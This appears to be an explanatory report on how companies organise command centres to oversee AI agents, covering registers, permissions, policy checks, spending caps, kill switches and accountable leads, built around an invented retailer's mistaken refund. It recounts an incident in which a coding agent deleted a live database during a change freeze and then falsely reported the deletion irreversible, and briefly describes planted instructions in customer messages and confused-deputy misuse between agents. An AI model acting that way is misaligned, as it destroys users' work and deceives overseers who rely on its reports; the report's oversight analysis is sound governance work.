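# AI agent command centres: how companies organise them and who should be in charge

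## What an AI agent command centre is and what it is for

An AI agent command centre is the unit of people, powers and tools that a company uses to coordinate and oversee its AI agents. Its staff keep a list of the company's agents, set the rules those agents work under, watch what they do and stop them when something goes wrong. Companies use different names for the unit; the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, for example, oversees its agents from an "AI operations center", according to Briefly's *How Big Four firm KPMG is protecting itself from AI agents*. Any company that wants a command centre has to decide how much the centre controls and how much it leaves to the departments that use the agents. It also has to decide who is in charge, which tends to be harder to agree on.

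### Agents, workflows and control planes

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions in other systems, such as sending a payment or changing a record. Unlike a simple chatbot, it runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, explains that the software plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools it has, observes the result and repeats the process. A shop's chatbot can explain the returns policy, while an agent can look up the order, find that the customer's card has expired, try another way of paying and send the money. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that, among the tools agents use, the share that edit files, run code or move money rose from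 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

A multi-agent workflow is work that passes through more than one agent, so that what one agent does depends on what another did before it. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link between them, even a file that both read and write. An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to others. Some coding tools already include one that splits a programming job among several worker agents running in parallel.

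The control plane is the software layer that registers agents, enforces their permissions, records their actions and can stop them. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* contrasts it with the "data plane", where each agent runs its tasks. An agent's request to another system goes through the control plane, which checks it against the company's rules before the action runs. IBM sells software for managing agents, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Checking permissions first can block a mistaken £5,000 refund before it is paid, whereas a log only helps afterwards.

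### The unit and the products that share its name

Several vendors sell software called a command centre. Collibra, which makes data management software for companies, launched its AI Command Center in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Collibra's launch statement describes "a unified control plane to see, monitor, and control AI systems and agents". Salesforce's Agentforce Command Centre shows the activity of a customer's working agents in one dashboard. Both products consist only of software, and each is a control plane or part of one.

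A company could run a crude command centre with a spreadsheet, a telephone list and an administrator who can revoke an agent's passwords. If it buys command centre software but appoints nobody to run it, it can see its agents well, but nobody is responsible for acting on what it sees. IBM's *The CIO’s playbook for managing multi-agent AI systems* makes a related point: "Observability does not equal control". Collibra's software displays signals about who owns each agent, but somebody has to assign the owners first.

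Collibra's launch statement also helped spread two figures now common in writing about agents: 91% of technology decision-makers say their companies are developing or rolling out agents, and only 48% have policies to oversee them. The 91% figure is sound but limited. The Harris Poll surveyed 304 people in the United States for Collibra between 19 and 25 September 2025, all directors or above with a say in data management, privacy or AI. The margin of error was 5.7 percentage points, and most of the companies that said yes were in the earlier stages.

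The 48% figure is less reliable. In the survey, 48% of respondents said their organisation was *establishing* formal policies and frameworks for governing AI. By the launch eight months later, Collibra was writing that fewer than half "have established the governance policies needed to oversee" agents, a claim about finished policies specifically for agents. NHIMG, a site about the security of machine identities, and SiliconANGLE both repeated this stronger version. The survey answer doesn't support it, because a company that finished its AI policy in 2024 might well not describe itself as establishing one, and a company with a general policy may have nothing on agents. The true share with policies for agents could therefore be higher or lower than 48%. In the same survey, 84% of respondents were confident in the governance of their organisation's agents, which would be surprising if half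 of them had no policies.

Other estimates of adoption vary mostly with whether the survey counts companies that are piloting, deploying or merely using agents. In 2025 KPMG found 65% of companies piloting agents, up from 37% a quarter earlier, but only 11% with agents in production. In 2026 KPMG put the share "actively deploying" them at more than half. IBM reports that 96% of enterprises use agents "in some capacity", which might include a company where one programmer uses a coding assistant. It also reports that 94% find that the uncoordinated spread of AI adds to security risk and complexity. KPMG and IBM both sell agents, software to manage them or advice about them. It seems safe to conclude that most large companies have some agents and that regular use grew fast between 2025 and 2026. These surveys don't establish how many companies have rules written for agents.

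### One refund, three agents

In an invented example, a retailer has 200 AI agents in customer service, finance and purchasing. A customer writes that her £180 coffee machine came four days late and she wants to return it, because she has bought another one elsewhere. She adds that the box was dented.

The customer service agent, which is the orchestrator for refunds, finds the order and chooses the reason code "damaged on arrival". Under the retailer's rules, the customer gets an immediate refund for a damaged item and need not return it. The agent then tells the finance agent to refund £180 and the purchasing agent to recover the cost from the manufacturer.

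The finance agent confirms that the order exists and that the customer paid £180, which is below its £250 limit, and refunds the customer. The purchasing agent finds a clause in the supply contract that makes the manufacturer pay for damaged goods, and files a claim for the wholesale price. Since this is the ninth damage report on the model in a month, it also cuts the next order by a fifth.

But nothing was wrong with the machine. The retailer has given away a product it could have resold, billed a supplier for a nonexistent fault and ordered too little stock for December.

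Each department's records look fine. Customer service has a happy customer and a case closed in two minutes. Finance has a payment that matches an order, and purchasing has a claim that fits the contract, with a supporting code. Someone in customer service could catch the wrong code by rereading the message, but the error looks like a slightly generous refund there, and its cost appears in purchasing, where nobody has the message.

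According to Reid and colleagues, a standard risk of linked agents is that information is scattered across them, with "no single record holding the whole picture", and often no agent checks the end result against the original request. They cite Barrak's experiment on a chain of agents that planned, carried out and criticised a task. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

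Their main remedy for muddled communication is the structured handoff, in which agents pass each other a form with fixed fields instead of free text. In one example, a booking agent receives a vague travel request, guesses the missing details and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty fields would have made it stop and ask. A form would help the retailer less, because its reason code was filled in but wrong. To catch that error, someone has to compare the customer's message with the supplier claim. They need access to more than one department's records and, for the check to be useful, the power to hold the payment or the claim.

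If refunds were the only workflow involved, a manager of the refund process would probably be enough, and the company wouldn't need a central unit. But the purchasing agent also takes tasks from other workflows, and a change that fixes refunds may break one of those. A company can also run many instances of one agent from the same design. Reid and colleagues point out that a single flaw then repeats identically in all of them, which doesn't happen with clerks who each make their own mistakes.

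The refund chain is somewhat ahead of common practice. When the same researchers consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found companies with plenty of agents, but few had connected them on purpose, and none had yet used explicit protocols to link different agents across several business functions. They also found that agents become connected by accident, through shared documents, calendars and code. If the retailer's purchasing agent reads the returns database every night, the chain exists even though nobody designed it. An accidental chain is arguably worse, since no orchestrator records what each agent passed to which other agent.

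### Responsibility, accountability and authority

Suppose the manufacturer disputes the claims and the retailer's managers ask who is in charge of refunds. The question conflates responsibility (doing the work), accountability (answering for it) and authority (being able to change or stop it).

When a human clerk issues a refund, her supervisor answers for it and can tell her to stop. In the invented retailer, agents do the work, and responsibility for it is separate from control over it. The head of customer service expects to answer for refunds, and the head of purchasing for supplier claims. Neither can change the customer service agent's instructions, because only an engineer in the IT department has permission to.

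Deloitte, a consultancy that advises on such matters, attributes the confusion over responsibility for agents to their being "neither capital nor labor", because they act like workers but companies fund them like technology. It warns that people may end up as the "default catch-all for approvals and blame". Those who might be held responsible for an agent's bad decision include its developer, the business unit that uses it, IT and risk management, according to PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight*, which relays an argument from *Harvard Business Review*.

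Writers on this subject use terms loosely. Reid and colleagues want each agent to have a "responsible party" who answers for it, which is an accountable party as defined above. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* divides accountability in two. Where people lead the workflow, whoever deploys an agent is accountable for its outputs, while accountability for configuring and training it is separate. McKinsey expects the two to merge as agents take over more of the work.

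The retailer has gone wrong by giving accountability and authority to different people. The head of customer service is accountable for the agent's refunds, so she apologises for them, but she has no authority to stop them. The engineer could switch the agent off in a minute, but he isn't accountable for the refunds, so he has no particular reason to notice a wrong reason code. He also has some reason not to be the person who halted refunds in the busiest week of the year.

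An accountable lead is a named person who both answers for what an agent or workflow does and has the power to change or stop it. Central authority is the power to set rules for all agents in the company and to pause any of them. The accountable lead and whoever holds central authority can therefore both stop the same agent, and they may disagree about whether to do so.

Some executive or function has to hold central authority over agents, and many could claim it. Stuart (2026), in *Harvard Business Review*, argues that they compete for it because agents affect technology, operations, finance, risk, human resources and data all at once. Most of the senior team therefore has a stake.

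| Executive | Main job | Stake in the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive (CEO) | Runs the company and settles disputes among the others | Answers to the board for the whole affair |
| Chief information officer (CIO) | Runs the company's internal IT | The systems the agents log in to |
| Chief technology officer (CTO) | Directs the technology the company builds | The design of agents built in-house |
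| Chief operating officer (COO) | Runs daily operations | The refund process from end to end |
| Chief financial officer (CFO) | Looks after money, accounts and spending controls | The payment and the supplier claim |
| Chief risk officer (CRO) | Assesses and limits risk across the company | The same error repeating in thousands of cases |
| Chief information security officer (CISO) | Protects systems and data | The agents' passwords and permissions |
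| Chief human resources officer (CHRO) | Oversees hiring, roles and training | The clerks who used to issue refunds and may now check them |
| Chief data officer (CDO) | Looks after the quality and use of data | The reason codes |
| Chief AI officer (CAIO) | Leads the company's use of AI | All 200 agents, perhaps with no power over the departments that use them |

### Older control rooms

Companies have built similar centres before. In a network operations centre, staff watch the company's connections and servers around the clock and restore service when something fails. In a security operations centre, they watch for break-ins to the company's computer systems and respond to them. In spaceflight mission control, specialists at consoles each monitor one system of the craft, and a flight director makes the decisions. Automation centres of excellence were set up for earlier office software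 that copied clerks' keystrokes. Their staff chose tools, set standards and helped departments automate their own routines.

An agent command centre could overwhelm its staff with alerts, as security command centres can. Security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among them. Security teams also had decades to agree on what to record. Records of what agents do are often spread among several parties who do not share them, and storing and processing a log of every step of every agent would be impractically expensive for a bank.

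For retailers, a closer comparison is the supply-chain control tower, which tracks goods from origin to destination. Thoughtworks' *The agentic control tower* describes what tends to happen when a shipment goes astray. Each function interprets the situation from its own perspective, the teams work out what happened from scattered dashboards, and by the time they understand it the disruption is under way. This is much the same problem as in the refund example. Thoughtworks is a consultancy and recommends adding agents to the tower, but its account of the problem is believable even if agents aren't the solution.

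Staff in a network or security centre mostly look for things that are broken or hostile. Staff who watch agents have a harder job in one respect, because they must judge whether work that looks ordinary is also correct. The mistaken refund was neither broken nor hostile, and it passed every check. To catch such mistakes, staff need to know about returns and supply contracts as well as software. They also need a person in the room with the power to decide, which mission control has and the control tower usually lacks. A flight director gets that power for one mission, over a crew and a ground team trained to expect it. At the retailer, the heads of customer service, finance and purchasing each ran their own part of the refund before anyone proposed a centre, so some of what the centre needs would have to come from them.

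## Deciding what the centre controls and what business units keep

Control of AI agents consists of several functions: keeping a register of agents, giving each one an identity and permissions, checking actions against rules before they run, recording what happened, evaluating whether the agents do their jobs well, limiting what they spend, and stopping them. A company can centralise some of these and leave the rest to business units. The gain from centralising varies a good deal from one function to the next, so it makes sense to decide about each separately.

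Bain, a management consultancy, groups the controls that an agent platform needs into five areas. Identity covers who each agent is and what it may access, and behaviours covers the limits on what it can do and consume while it runs. Context is the information the agent acts on, observability and evaluation show whether it works, and accountability means that people remain responsible for the results. Bain's main argument is that most companies' controls consist of documents and meetings, which can't keep up with hundreds of agents acting thousands of times a day. Software enforces a rule every time, without relying on someone to remember to check a policy document.

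Bain makes a good argument but offers little evidence for it. It has no data comparing companies that use these controls with companies that don't. Its main example is a 2025 incident in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, then wrongly told the developer that the deletion couldn't be undone. The incident shows that an agent's own report can be false, but not that the five areas would have prevented the deletion.

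Context is the area companies might most easily overlook. The platform has to keep an agent's instructions apart from the emails and documents it reads, because anyone can plant an instruction in those. If the retailer's customer had written "log this as damaged, no return required", a badly built agent might have obeyed her. Central engineers can build that separation once for all 200 agents. They are less likely to notice that the agent is using last year's returns policy, a mistake customer service would spot at once.

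### The register and agent identities

Bain wants the register to record each agent's permissions, degree of autonomy, owner, permitted models and whether it is in development, on trial or in live use. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a longer entry, called an agent capability contract, that also states what the agent must not do, what test evidence it needs, when it must hand a case to a person and how the company will retire it.

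He grades autonomy from 0 to 4. At level 0 an agent only reads, sorts and explains. At level 1 it drafts something for a person to carry out, and at level 2 it prepares an action that a person must approve. Level 3 agents carry out reversible or low-risk actions themselves, and level 4 agents carry out high-impact ones. The retailer's finance agent, which pays refunds up to £250 without approval, would be at level 3.

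The case for a single register of agents is strong, because an incomplete one is of little use. Before the retailer changes its returns database, someone needs to know every agent that reads it, including the purchasing agent that nobody in customer service thinks about. Getting every agent onto the register is difficult. Cox (2026), in *The Control Tower Fallacy*, a paper for the software company Workato, cites research by the analyst firm Gartner in which 60% of IT and security respondents had evidence of unsanctioned agents in their organisations or suspected there were some. A company that asks departments to declare their agents will miss these. Tying the register to the login system works better, because an agent without an entry gets no credentials, but it still misses agents that employees run under their own logins.

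Central staff are badly placed to keep the entries accurate. Customer service might rewrite its agent's instructions and change what the agent does more than a new permission would. Cox writes that in most deployments anyone with access to the platform can make such a change, with no approval and no record of the earlier version. He gives no figure for "most", but the remedy takes little effort. The business unit can write the entry, and the platform can save each version of the instructions with the name of whoever changed them.

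An agent with its own credentials can prove who it is, and the identity system can then give it access to particular systems, for particular actions and for a limited time. Bain wants permissions limited to the minimum for the task and set to expire. According to Cox, most agents use a generic system account instead, which he compares to a master key issued to nobody in particular. The payment system's log then shows something like "AI_AGENT_01", and an investigator can't tell from it who authorised the payment.

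Cox proposes that an agent carry the identity of the person who authorised it, so that that person's name appears in the log and the agent can do only what that person can do. This suits an assistant that books travel for one employee, but it fits the refund chain less well because a customer's message can start the chain with no clerk involved. For such cases, Cox would record whoever approved the standing rule, such as the manager who decided that an agent may pay invoices under $50 without review. At the retailer, that would be the head of customer service. But she can presumably open every customer's account and approve refunds of any size, so the agent also needs its own, much narrower permissions.

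Linked agents make permissions harder to check. The customer service agent can't make payments, but it can get £180 paid by asking the finance agent. Reid and colleagues warn that agents tend to treat requests from other agents as authorised. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Reid and colleagues say that when an agent creates further agents, they should generally get only a subset of its permissions. To enforce any of this, the identity system has to follow requests from one department to the next, which is the best reason for having a single system.

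With a single identity system, however, an outage locks out all 200 agents, and a thief with the administrator's password can use any of them. Central staff also don't know what each job requires, and if they guess, they may grant too much access or hold up a harmless agent for weeks. It is sensible for the business unit to state what its agent needs and for the centre to issue and revoke the credentials.

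### Checking an action before it runs

Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, describe one design for a control plane's policy check in detail. The software puts every request into the same form: who is asking (the principal), what they want to do (the action), what they want to do it to (the resource) and the circumstances (the context). It compares the request, p, with the company's rules, Π, and returns a decision, d, together with a list of obligations, Γ:

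Eval(p, Π) = (d, Γ)

The decision is "allow", "deny" or "approve". "Approve" means the action waits until a person has approved it. Obligations are other things the system must then do, such as writing an audit record or removing personal data.

Suppose the retailer has three rules: the finance agent may refund customers, refunds above £250 need a person's approval, and nobody may refund the same order twice. A refund of £180 matches only the first rule, so it goes ahead. A refund of £300 matches the first two, and it waits for approval because "approve" outranks "allow". If someone has already refunded the order, the refund is denied, because "deny" outranks both. A request that matches no rule is also denied.

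That ranking suits a company that wants to share authority. The centre can write bans that apply everywhere, and each unit can write permissions for its own agents. A unit can't loosen a central ban, because "deny" always takes precedence, but it can tighten the rules for its own agents without asking anyone. Customer service could, for example, start requiring a photograph for damage claims.

Raghav and colleagues all work at SuperAgentX AI, so their evidence that the design works comes from developers testing their own product. Their prototype gave the expected decision in all nine test cases, which confirms little more than that the ranking operates as written. Decisions were usually fast, with a median of about 3 milliseconds with 1,000 rules and 17 milliseconds with 5,000 rules, although the slowest 5% with 5,000 rules took more than 108 milliseconds. A tool that finds and removes personal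 data added about 2.4 seconds. On the team's own benchmark of 1,400 scenarios, in fields such as banking, healthcare and insurance, the prototype decided correctly 94.1% of the time. It got about 83 wrong, and the seriousness of those errors depends heavily on whether they blocked harmless actions or allowed harmful ones.

So there is evidence that such a check can run fast enough for a business. But none of the tests involve a company using it for real work, and they don't compare one central check with several local ones. The design also depends on an AI model to translate requests written in ordinary language into the standard form. If the model labels a deletion as a read, the check will apply its rules correctly but to the wrong request. The paper reports one test of this translation step.

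The check wouldn't have stopped the coffee-machine refund either, because no rule forbade it. Raghav and colleagues accept that the software cannot enforce a requirement that nobody has written as a rule. A rule requiring a photograph might have caught the mistake, but the people likely to think of it are customer service staff, who have read many messages about dented boxes.

Centralising the check also creates a single point of failure. Raghav and colleagues say companies need explicit arrangements for when a component is unavailable. If the check goes down on the Friday before Christmas, the retailer can let its agents act unchecked or leave them idle. It would probably want to stop payments but keep answering questions about delivery dates, and it has to decide this in advance.

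### Records and evaluation

After the Replit incident, it would be unwise to let agents keep the only record of their own work. Bain recommends that companies check agents' actions against the systems the agents used, and keep a tamperproof record that non-engineers can follow. For a refund, the company would check the payment ledger rather than trust the agent's note that it paid.

Reid and colleagues suggest logging what each linked agent inferred as well as what it received. The retailer's log would then show the message ("four days late", "box dented") beside the inference ("damaged on arrival"), and anyone who read the two together would see the mistake. They would still need to be looking at the right case, so it is valuable for the centre to set a common log format and a single case number that follows the refund through all three departments.

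The retailer could keep the full text of customers' messages in each unit and have the centre hold only the index, opening a case when something looks wrong. A central store of every customer's messages would attract thieves and let central staff read a great deal they have no reason to see.

Business units have the strongest case for keeping evaluation. This means checking whether an agent is fit for its purpose, before launch and continuously afterwards, which only people who know that purpose can do. For example, customer service staff, unlike engineers, can say whether a working machine in a dented box counts as damaged, and they have years of past cases to build tests from. Bain suggests exposing an agent to real work in stages, starting with made-up data, then having it work alongside people, then running a small pilot. It adds that agents should get more autonomy because they have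 performed well in tests, not because a launch date is near.

The tests also have to account for volume. In Cox's example, a system that processes documents with 97% accuracy still gets 300 out of 10,000 wrong.

However, Reid and colleagues point out that some behaviour arises only when agents interact, so testing agents one at a time will miss it. At the retailer, the finance agent would pass any reasonable test of whether it pays valid refunds under £250, and the purchasing agent would pass a test of whether it claims for goods that arrive damaged. The fault lies in the steps from the message to the claim, which no department owns. The centre should therefore test whole workflows. It should probably also see the units' own tests, since a department keen to launch has some reason to write easy ones.

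### Spending limits and the power to stop

Agents run up bills with model providers, which charge by the token (a small piece of text). Some agents also spend the company's money directly, by paying refunds or ordering stock. Limits on these two kinds of spending work differently.

Model bills can grow quickly because an agent may reason in circles, repeat a failed step or call on other agents that do the same. According to Cox, Uber's chief operating officer acknowledged in May 2026 that the company had used up its annual AI budget in four months. Cox also describes an experiment in which a software founder ran 100 coding agents for a month without a budget and spent $1.3 million on tokens. Bain recommends that the platform enforce hard caps on spending, running time and the number of tools an agent may use in sequence. Under Cox's scheme, each type of task has a token budget, and a task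 that exceeds its budget without a result goes to a person.

Central staff should set the total budget for agents because they can see the whole bill and negotiate with suppliers. If they also set each agent's cap, they will eventually cut off customer service during a busy period such as mid-December, when heavy use raises its agents' costs. Business units know when their demand peaks, so they can divide their own share of the budget among their agents.

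A £250 limit on each refund does not cap the company's total loss. A thousand wrong refunds of £180 cost £180,000, and none of them exceeds the limit. The retailer also needs a running total, such as the amount the finance agent has paid for damage today. A simple policy check can't keep one because it judges each request separately. Raghav and colleagues sketch a version that tracks earlier requests, but only in an appendix of extensions they did not test. Meanwhile, the retailer could keep the total in its payment system, where the finance department already knows how to set limits.

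A company can stop an agent by halting its software or by revoking its credentials so that other systems refuse its requests. Revoking credentials matters most for a rented agent, because the vendor runs the software but the company controls access to its own systems. A circuit breaker can stop an agent automatically when, say, its error rate passes a threshold, and simple fixed rules or people then take over the work. Bain insists that a company doesn't have a kill switch unless it has tested it.

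Stopping an agent doesn't undo its work. If the retailer halts the finance agent after an hour of wrong refunds, the purchasing agent may still be filing claims against the manufacturer. Someone in the centre can see the whole chain and stop both agents, but someone in customer service will often notice the trouble sooner, because customers ring up. Stopping agents is therefore one function that a company can give to both. The risk is an unnecessary pause, which can be expensive in December but usually does less damage than a fault that each party expected the other to stop. Both should agree before the agent restarts, because whoever stopped it had a reason that the other may not know.

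### Seeing and blocking

Cox mainly criticises the "control tower", by which he means monitoring software that shows what a company's agents are doing. He argues that buyers mistake it for governance, and compares this to an airport with a superb control tower and no passenger screening, where the controllers follow every plane but have no idea who is on board. Workato sells software that connects a company's systems, and a good part of the paper explains why companies should invest in that, so it is reasonable to ask whether the argument holds up without the sales pitch.

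A basic command centre only displays what agents do. Suppose the customer service agent starts coding every late delivery as damaged, and the finance agent pays 40 refunds an hour at £180 each. If a member of staff notices after three hours, the dashboard will have accurately shown £21,600 of mistaken refunds without stopping any of them. A rule that holds damage refunds for approval after the first 20 would have limited the loss to £3,600, even if nobody had been watching.

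Cox draws the line between the two kinds of product too sharply, though. By his own account, the control tower issues the instruction when somebody needs to halt an agent. A tower with a working stop button therefore provides some control and is much better than a screen that only displays what agents do, although it acts late, stops whole agents rather than single payments, and depends on someone paying attention.

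His test for vendors is also odd. He would have buyers ask whose identity the company's own systems record when an agent acts. The answer helps a company see what its agents did, but recording a name for every action would not have prevented any of the 120 wrong refunds. A buyer can find out whether a product can block an action by having a test agent attempt a forbidden payment and checking whether the money moved.

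A company that can block agents' actions still needs the dashboard, because someone has to notice a new kind of mistake before anyone can write a rule against it. Bain makes the related point that a kill switch is useless to a supervisor who has no signal of when to press it.

### Three structures

Companies could divide these functions in dozens of ways, but most discussion focuses on three structures. In a fully centralised structure, the centre builds, runs and controls every agent, and departments ask it for the agents they want. In a fully distributed structure, each department builds, runs and controls its own. In a hub-and-spoke structure, which lies between the two, a central team sets standards and provides tools, and the business units build and run their own agents.

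| | Fully central | Hub and spoke | Fully distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to launch, because every request joins one queue; quick to stop everything | Quick within the standards; slow when a unit wants an exception | Quick to launch; slow when a fault crosses departments |
| Consistency | High | High where shared software enforces the rules, otherwise up to the units | Low |
| Local knowledge | Weak | Good where units write their own rules and tests | Strong inside a department, weak between departments |
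| Exposure to a single failure | One outage or one bad rule affects every agent | The same for whatever the units share | No common outage in theory, but the weakest department can damage systems that all of them use |

These ratings come from reasoning about how the structures operate, not from measured results, and the last row is the least certain. A distributed company may believe it has spread its risk when every department has bought agents that run on the same model. Reid and colleagues list this "model monoculture" as a risk factor because agents with a common model share its blind spots and are less likely to correct one another. A central team that chooses one model as its standard creates the same problem, but it is also probably the only party able to notice it.

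Schneider Electric, the energy technology company, uses hub and spoke. IBM's *The rise and ROI of the chief AI officer* describes a central AI team in charge of strategy, standards and tooling, with execution embedded in business units. Philippe Rambach, Schneider's chief AI officer, says this keeps AI close to operational problems and avoids fragmented and duplicated effort. Schneider created his role in 2021 and filled it from inside the company. It already had AI projects in energy management, industrial automation and sustainability, so its spokes came before its hub, as the retailer's did. The appointment helped to consolidate those projects.

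The case is weak evidence for the structure. The account comes from the executive who runs the arrangement, and IBM gives no results for it, such as launch times, costs or faults avoided. Schneider also designed it for AI in general, before most companies had anything like today's agents. The phrase "strategy, standards and tooling" doesn't specify who may stop an agent that is paying out money, or whose rule applies when two conflict.

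Other companies have centralised tools in a similar way. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025), a report by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG, which sponsored the research, describes a hub at the software company SAP. It connects SAP's business applications to various language models and lets the company apply its security, privacy and compliance controls in one place. The payroll company ADP built a shared platform for making agents, which lets it add new capabilities quickly as tax rules change across hundreds of localities. ADP's case suggests that a company can use one platform without applying the same rules everywhere.

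Ransbotham and colleagues advise companies to build central infrastructure of this kind before they deploy autonomous agents across business units. They support this with an expected 250% growth in AI decision-making authority. In their spring 2025 survey of 2,102 people, 10% agreed that AI systems had decision-making authority at the time, and 35% expected it in three years. The 250% is the growth between those two shares, so it doesn't measure how much authority anyone will give to agents.

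In the same survey, 58% of respondents at organisations that use agents extensively expected their governance structure to change within three years, compared with 37% at organisations with no plans to adopt agents. The figures don't show whether the extensive users expect to centralise, or whether organisations that have centralised fared better.

The advice is still sensible, because it's easier to require a register entry for the first agent than for the two-hundredth. But many companies have missed the chance to start with the first agent. By the time of the survey, 35% of organisations had adopted agents in some form, often because their software suppliers had added agents to products they already used.

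deVadoss raises an objection to the whole emphasis on central control. He argues that strong controls don't make up for badly designed agents, and compares five designs on 10,000 tasks. A set of 24 agents with strict policies and good records, but badly divided jobs, completed 50.8% of the tasks safely, meaning without breaking a policy or corrupting an agent's memory. His own design managed 70.6%. These numbers prove little, because the outcomes appear to come from a formula rather than from live agents. The formula lowers the chance of success with every handoff between agents, and the badly designed set has more than twice as many handoffs as his own. Its poor score follows largely from what he assumed.

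deVadoss may well be right anyway. The simplest fix for the retailer's error is to have the customer service agent ask "Does the machine work?" before it chooses a reason code. No register, policy check or kill switch would have produced that design change. But deVadoss doesn't want to abolish central controls. In his model, removing the policy check nearly doubles the number of violations.

### Dividing the functions at the retailer

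Hub and spoke is probably the right structure for the invented retailer. Its workflows cross departments, so it can't leave all control to the departments, but customer service has the knowledge that would have prevented the mistaken refund. Because the retailer already has 200 agents, it can't build the centre before deploying any. It would do well to start with the register, the logins and the power to stop agents, which require little knowledge of each department's work, and then move the policy checks to the centre one workflow at a time.

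Some of the assignments below are debatable. For example, finance should set refund limits because it is already responsible for payments and knows what a normal day's payments look like, but it might want the centre to set them to avoid blame.

| Function | Held by | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Register of agents | Centre | One list of all 200 agents, and no login without an entry; units must report changes |
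| Agent identity | Centre | Each agent gets its own login, which the centre can revoke |
| Permissions | Both | Purchasing states what its agent needs; the centre looks for risky combinations across departments and sets expiry dates |
| Policy checks before an action | Both | The centre runs the software and writes company-wide bans; customer service writes the rules on damage claims |
| Records of actions | Both | The centre sets the format and the case number; units keep the full text |
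| Evaluation of a single agent | Business unit | Customer service tests reason codes against its past cases |
| Evaluation of a whole workflow | Centre | Staff compare a sample of customers' messages with the supplier claims that resulted |
| Limits on model bills | Both | The centre sets the company's total; each unit divides its share and plans for December |
| Limits on refunds and orders | Business unit | Finance sets the £250 limit and a daily total; purchasing limits how far its agent may change an order |
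| Power to stop | Both | Either can stop an agent at once; both must agree before it restarts |

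## Naming an accountable person for each agent and workflow

At the retailer, both the centre and the business unit can stop an agent. But a clerk who notices a run of odd refunds on a Saturday needs the name and phone number of a specific person.

Many office workers apparently don't know who is accountable for the AI agents they work with. Asana, which sells software for managing work, surveyed 2,025 office workers in the United States and Britain in August 2025, according to HR Dive. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports that a third had no idea whom to contact when a problem with AI arose. *Workers want to hand over a third of their jobs to AI* reports that a third either thought nobody was responsible for an agent's mistakes or didn't know whom to blame. These findings differ, because an employee could know which helpdesk to call and still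 think nobody is responsible. The second is probably closer to the questionnaire, because it appears with the other answers: 22% would blame the end user, 20% the IT team and 9% whoever created the agent.

The survey measures what employees believe, so it can't distinguish companies that have named nobody from those that have named someone but not told staff. Asana also had a commercial interest, since it announced its own AI agents on the day the survey came out (Asana, 2025). Still, nearly a third of the organisations surveyed let employees create agents without a manager's approval, and only 12% review the agents employees create. In those companies, many agents probably have no owner except the person who made them, who may not see themselves as the owner.

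### Who answers for what

McKinsey sorts workflows by how much the agents do on their own. In a human-led workflow, agents assist and people decide. At one beverage company, for example, agents collected customers' comments while product managers chose what to make. In an agent-led workflow, agents do most of the work but leave critical decisions to people, as at a homebuilder where sales staff still negotiated the contracts. In a fully agentic workflow, agents operate independently, as in a grocer's system that recommends products to shoppers while staff monitor and adjust it.

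A trial at the security company eSentire shows what "human-led" can mean in practice. Over ten months, 45 security analysts put more than 3,000 questions to GPT-4, a model now several generations old. ITPro reports that they asked for an explicit recommendation in only 4% of those questions. The analysts mostly wanted help reading technical data and made the decisions themselves, so it was fair to hold them accountable for those decisions.

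McKinsey separates accountability for an agent's outputs from accountability for its configuration only in human-led workflows. In its example of a shop that sends personalised emails, the marketing managers set the aims, approve the text and are accountable for what goes out. A marketing operations specialist tunes the agents and is accountable for their accuracy and safeguards.

McKinsey doesn't explain why the lines would probably merge in the other two kinds of workflow, but there is a good reason. A marketing manager who reads every email can correct a bad one herself, but when nobody reads the output, the main way to improve it is to change the agent. Someone who answers for that output without controlling the agent's configuration can do little to improve it. The retailer's refund workflow is fully agentic, because no human makes a decision between the customer's message and the supplier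 claim. Whoever answers for its refunds should therefore answer for its configuration too. That person doesn't need to be able to write the instructions, as long as they have the authority to make an engineer change them.

McKinsey suggests a possible third line, for curating the company's stock of agents. The curator, typically in central IT, makes sure that agents meet common standards and don't duplicate each other. At the retailer, the curator might notice that finance and purchasing are each about to buy an agent that reads supplier contracts, but wouldn't be accountable for a wrong refund.

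Singapore's government divides responsibility by team instead. It launched its guidance for companies in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and revised it in May. Under the revised text, the media and technology regulator IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, which data they may reach and how problems are escalated. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and attack the agents to find weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults. The company also has to specify in its contracts outside suppliers' obligations on security, performance and data protection. If a supplier discloses too little about its agent, the company should consider another product or give the agent less to do.

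The framework offers this as an illustration. It helps ensure that no task is missed, but it's less useful after something has gone wrong. At the retailer, the leaders could have approved refund agents, the product team tested each one, the security team kept intruders out and the clerks reported every fault they saw, and the manufacturer would still have been billed for a working coffee machine. The framework also recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. In the refund chain, the supervising agent would be the one that chose the wrong code. Only naming a human user gives the Saturday clerk somebody to call.

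A case study in the same framework comes closer to naming someone. PwC Singapore uses three linked agents to draft research for internal reports, and gives the whole application a "use case owner", who remains accountable for its responsible use and for making sure people oversee it. A risk team advises on access and controls, in-house developers build and monitor the agents, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. That check makes the owner's job fairly easy, whereas the retailer's refund is paid before anyone reviews it.

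### What the lead needs

Suppose the retailer wants to make its returns manager, who reports to the chief operating officer, the accountable lead for refunds. She can already tell a dented box from a broken machine, and she knows that some customers call a late parcel "damaged" because they have learned that it gets them a refund. She needs this knowledge of returns much more than she needs to know about language models.

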